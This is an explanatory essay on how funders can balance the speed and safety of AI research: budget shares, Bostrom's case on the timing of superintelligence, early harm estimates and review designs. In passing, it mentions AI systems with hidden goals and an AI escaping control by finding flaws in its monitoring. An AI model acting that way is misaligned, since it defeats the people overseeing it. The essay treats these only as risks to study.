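Sandberg's example in *Differential Technology Development* is vaccines, which Europeans could in principle have developed before they began long sea voyages. That would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. Sandberg would put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into blocking dangerous ones, because none of the historical bans he examined was fully effective. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, and when a single authority could decide. The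 most powerful AI models need huge data centres, but many people want them and no single authority can decide whether to ban them.

Sandberg also describes what can happen when a funder withdraws. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Private donors continued to pay for such research, and some states funded it to keep scientists from leaving.

It is also hard to know which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a missile shield seems defensive but could make its owner more willing to attack first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and even superintelligence, which he hoped would help people manage the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen worries that funders already base decisions on differential technological development and could cause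 more problems than they solve. He recommends that different, independent people regularly reassess a line of research.

*Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (2026) notes that the outcome for dual-use systems, such as AI that finds software weaknesses, depends partly on whether safeguards arrive before offensive abilities do. A funder could give the makers of important software early access to such a system so they can fix the weaknesses it finds, although this would not help users who never install the fixes.

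AI safety researchers disagree about a newer version of the strategy, which is to make AI better at the kinds of reasoning that safety research needs, such as philosophy. The opening post of a LessWrong discussion, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, argues that better reasoning about messy problems would also speed up AI development in general. A defender of the strategy replies that outsiders would add little to what companies already do. The defender worries more about skills that companies do not train deliberately and that could help an AI escape control, such as finding flaws in its monitoring systems.

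### One-third of AI research budgets

A funder can also fix safety's share of the budget in advance. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Bengio and colleagues argue mainly from two premises. They think problems such as opaque decisions and hidden goals are unlikely to disappear as models grow, so safety needs its own research, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. They do not calculate the one-third figure, so someone who accepts both premises could still prefer a fifth or a half.

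Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. By standard estimates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's output per person. If a 1% risk from AI is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national output each year to reduce it. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of output, or roughly $300 billion a year in the United States, was justified without counting future generations. The justified amount depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

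It is unclear how quickly the field could use such sums. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 52 of 53 respondents rated at least one direction in AI reliability and security research as both important and tractable. But experts usually think their own field is worth funding, and the result does not show how much money these directions could absorb. *Expert Survey* recommends that funders start with programmes of under $10 million for work such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and fund costlier security work later.

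A fixed share also does not slow capabilities research by itself, although it may take money from it. In Gan's race model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller reduction than the common limit on research produces. Gan (2026) also finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that companies should do more of the extra safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. A funder that promises to spend an average of a third on safety over ten years should therefore not leave most of that spending for the last three.

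Applying the same share to every call or project would be wasteful, because research on autonomous agents raises more safety questions than research on corrosion. The rule makes more sense for a funder's whole AI budget.

### The case that delay costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Superintelligence might save people alive today from dying of age and disease. If only their interests count, Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

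A funder can make a crude estimate of how much a delay must reduce the risk of human extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month, which is about 0.06% of the eight billion people alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a month's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. A year's delay would have to lower it by more than 0.75 points, so safety work that cut the chance from 10% to 9% would be enough, but a cut to 9.5% would not.

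In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. He describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in his abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A funder that agreed would release research money quickly and save its strictest conditions for deployment. That plan assumes that an undeployed system is safe to have, which may not be true if the system can escape or be stolen.

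In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the analysis leaves out important factors, including the view that people should above all minimise the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances (*full speed ahead*).

The acceptable risk also depends on how much people value extra wealth. In slides on the economics of AI, Jones (2025) calculates that a society with one common set of preferences would accept a one-time 33% chance that AI kills everyone in return for much faster growth. If extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich, the figure falls to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, these more cautious people would accept about 25%. These calculations concern AI that transforms medicine or the whole economy, so they give little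 reason to rush funding for projects with smaller benefits, such as a music recommender.

The strategic argument for speed is that a slow country loses the advantages of being first. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Governance and Geopolitics of Emerging Technology* (2026) accepts this, but adds that national monopolies on technology are increasingly difficult to maintain. A lead of only months is a weaker reason than a permanent lead to skip a two-month review, unless those months are decisive. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown would need an international agreement.

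Safety and speed do not always conflict. DARPA expects its safety research to speed up adoption, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), uncertainty about safety is already holding adoption back.

### Judging harm early

All these rules require somebody to estimate harm before it happens. Sandberg mentions the Collingridge dilemma: people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but they can't yet see where it is going. By the time they know what harm it does, companies have invested in it and users depend on it.

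In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asked whether a philanthropic funder should want science to go faster, given that it could help people to engineer deadly viruses. Clancy estimated that the benefits outweigh the harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, leaving aside disasters that would end civilisation. Forecasts from a large tournament were well below this level. But even after long discussion, specialists' estimates of the yearly risk of human extinction were about 140 times as high as those of generalist forecasters with strong records.

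A disagreement of that size makes the review formula much less useful. If one group puts the chance of harm at 0.02% and another at 2.8%, the ambulance example's threshold of 1.7% lies between them. The funder should then try to learn more, or choose a rule that works tolerably well under both estimates. A cheap review with no delay, for instance, wastes little if the lower estimate is right.

In 1955, the physicist and mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful technologies from harmful ones. In his words, it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy around military science would last perhaps five years at most. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

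Testing existing AI systems is also only a partial solution because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. The ability may appear with a slightly different task or more training. They therefore propose requiring developers of the most powerful systems to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, rather than requiring the government to prove danger. This is reasonable for a company with a billion-dollar model, but a two-person university team could spend its whole grant trying to comply.

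### Funding designs and their weaknesses

Delay is usually the biggest drawback of a review, so funders can gain a lot by reviewing only the riskiest projects. Suppose the funder in the ambulance example receives 100 similar proposals, ten with a 5% chance of harm and 90 with a 0.1% chance. Reviewing all of them prevents harm worth about 89 but loses 250. Reviewing only the ten riskiest prevents 75 and loses 25. Bengio and colleagues likewise want regulators to spare low-risk academic research and concentrate on the few most powerful systems. The main weakness of this approach is that the initial sorting can miss risky projects. If it misses three of the ten, the net gain falls from 50 to 35, and the missed projects may be the ones their applicants described least candidly.

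A fast lane gives urgent projects a quicker review without exempting them. In the emergency example, where the result loses 39% of its value each month, a two-month review is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 13%. For a three-day review, the threshold is about 1.1% if the review is equally thorough, or 3.3% if haste means it removes only 10% of the harm instead of 30%. But almost every applicant can call its work urgent. Restricting the fast lane to public emergencies, as China does, addresses this problem but may exclude a medical project that really cannot wait.

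A funder can also pay in stages, as some venture firms do. The ambulance team might receive $300,000 to train its model on old recordings and another $700,000 once the model passes a safety test. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports the general idea with a model in which a regulator adjusts how widely a technology may spread as people learn about its harms. Slower expansion also leaves time to develop safeguards. But staged payment works only if the danger comes late in the project. If the first $300,000 produces a recipe for a toxin, people will still know the recipe even if the funder withholds the remaining $700,000.

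A funder can also pay for safety staff within a project. A specialist who joins the ambulance team from the start can test each version while the others continue working, so the project loses little time. If this cost the same $200,000 as the review and was equally effective, it would be worthwhile at any chance of harm above 0.13%. The closest current proposal, made by Amodei and supported by Lifland, would legally require companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The main weakness of paying for staff within a project is that a specialist who needs the team leader's approval for the next contract may hesitate to report a serious fault. The funder could employ the specialist directly, but a small university team might then treat its colleague as an inspector.

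Reserving a share of the budget for safety research protects it from competition with projects that promise quicker results. However, this approach depends on how projects are labelled, and the larger the share, the more applicants gain by relabelling their work as safety research. If independent experts find wrongly labelled projects, the funder could move them to its general budget. The funder should also be able to carry unspent money over to the next year, so that it does not have to fund weak proposals to reach its target.

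Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that does not yet exist. For example, several cities could promise to buy the first dispatch system that handles every accent equally well. This would reward both speed and safety, as long as the test measures what the cities care about. If a team could win the contract by preparing only for the accents in the test, ambulances could still reach callers with other accents late.
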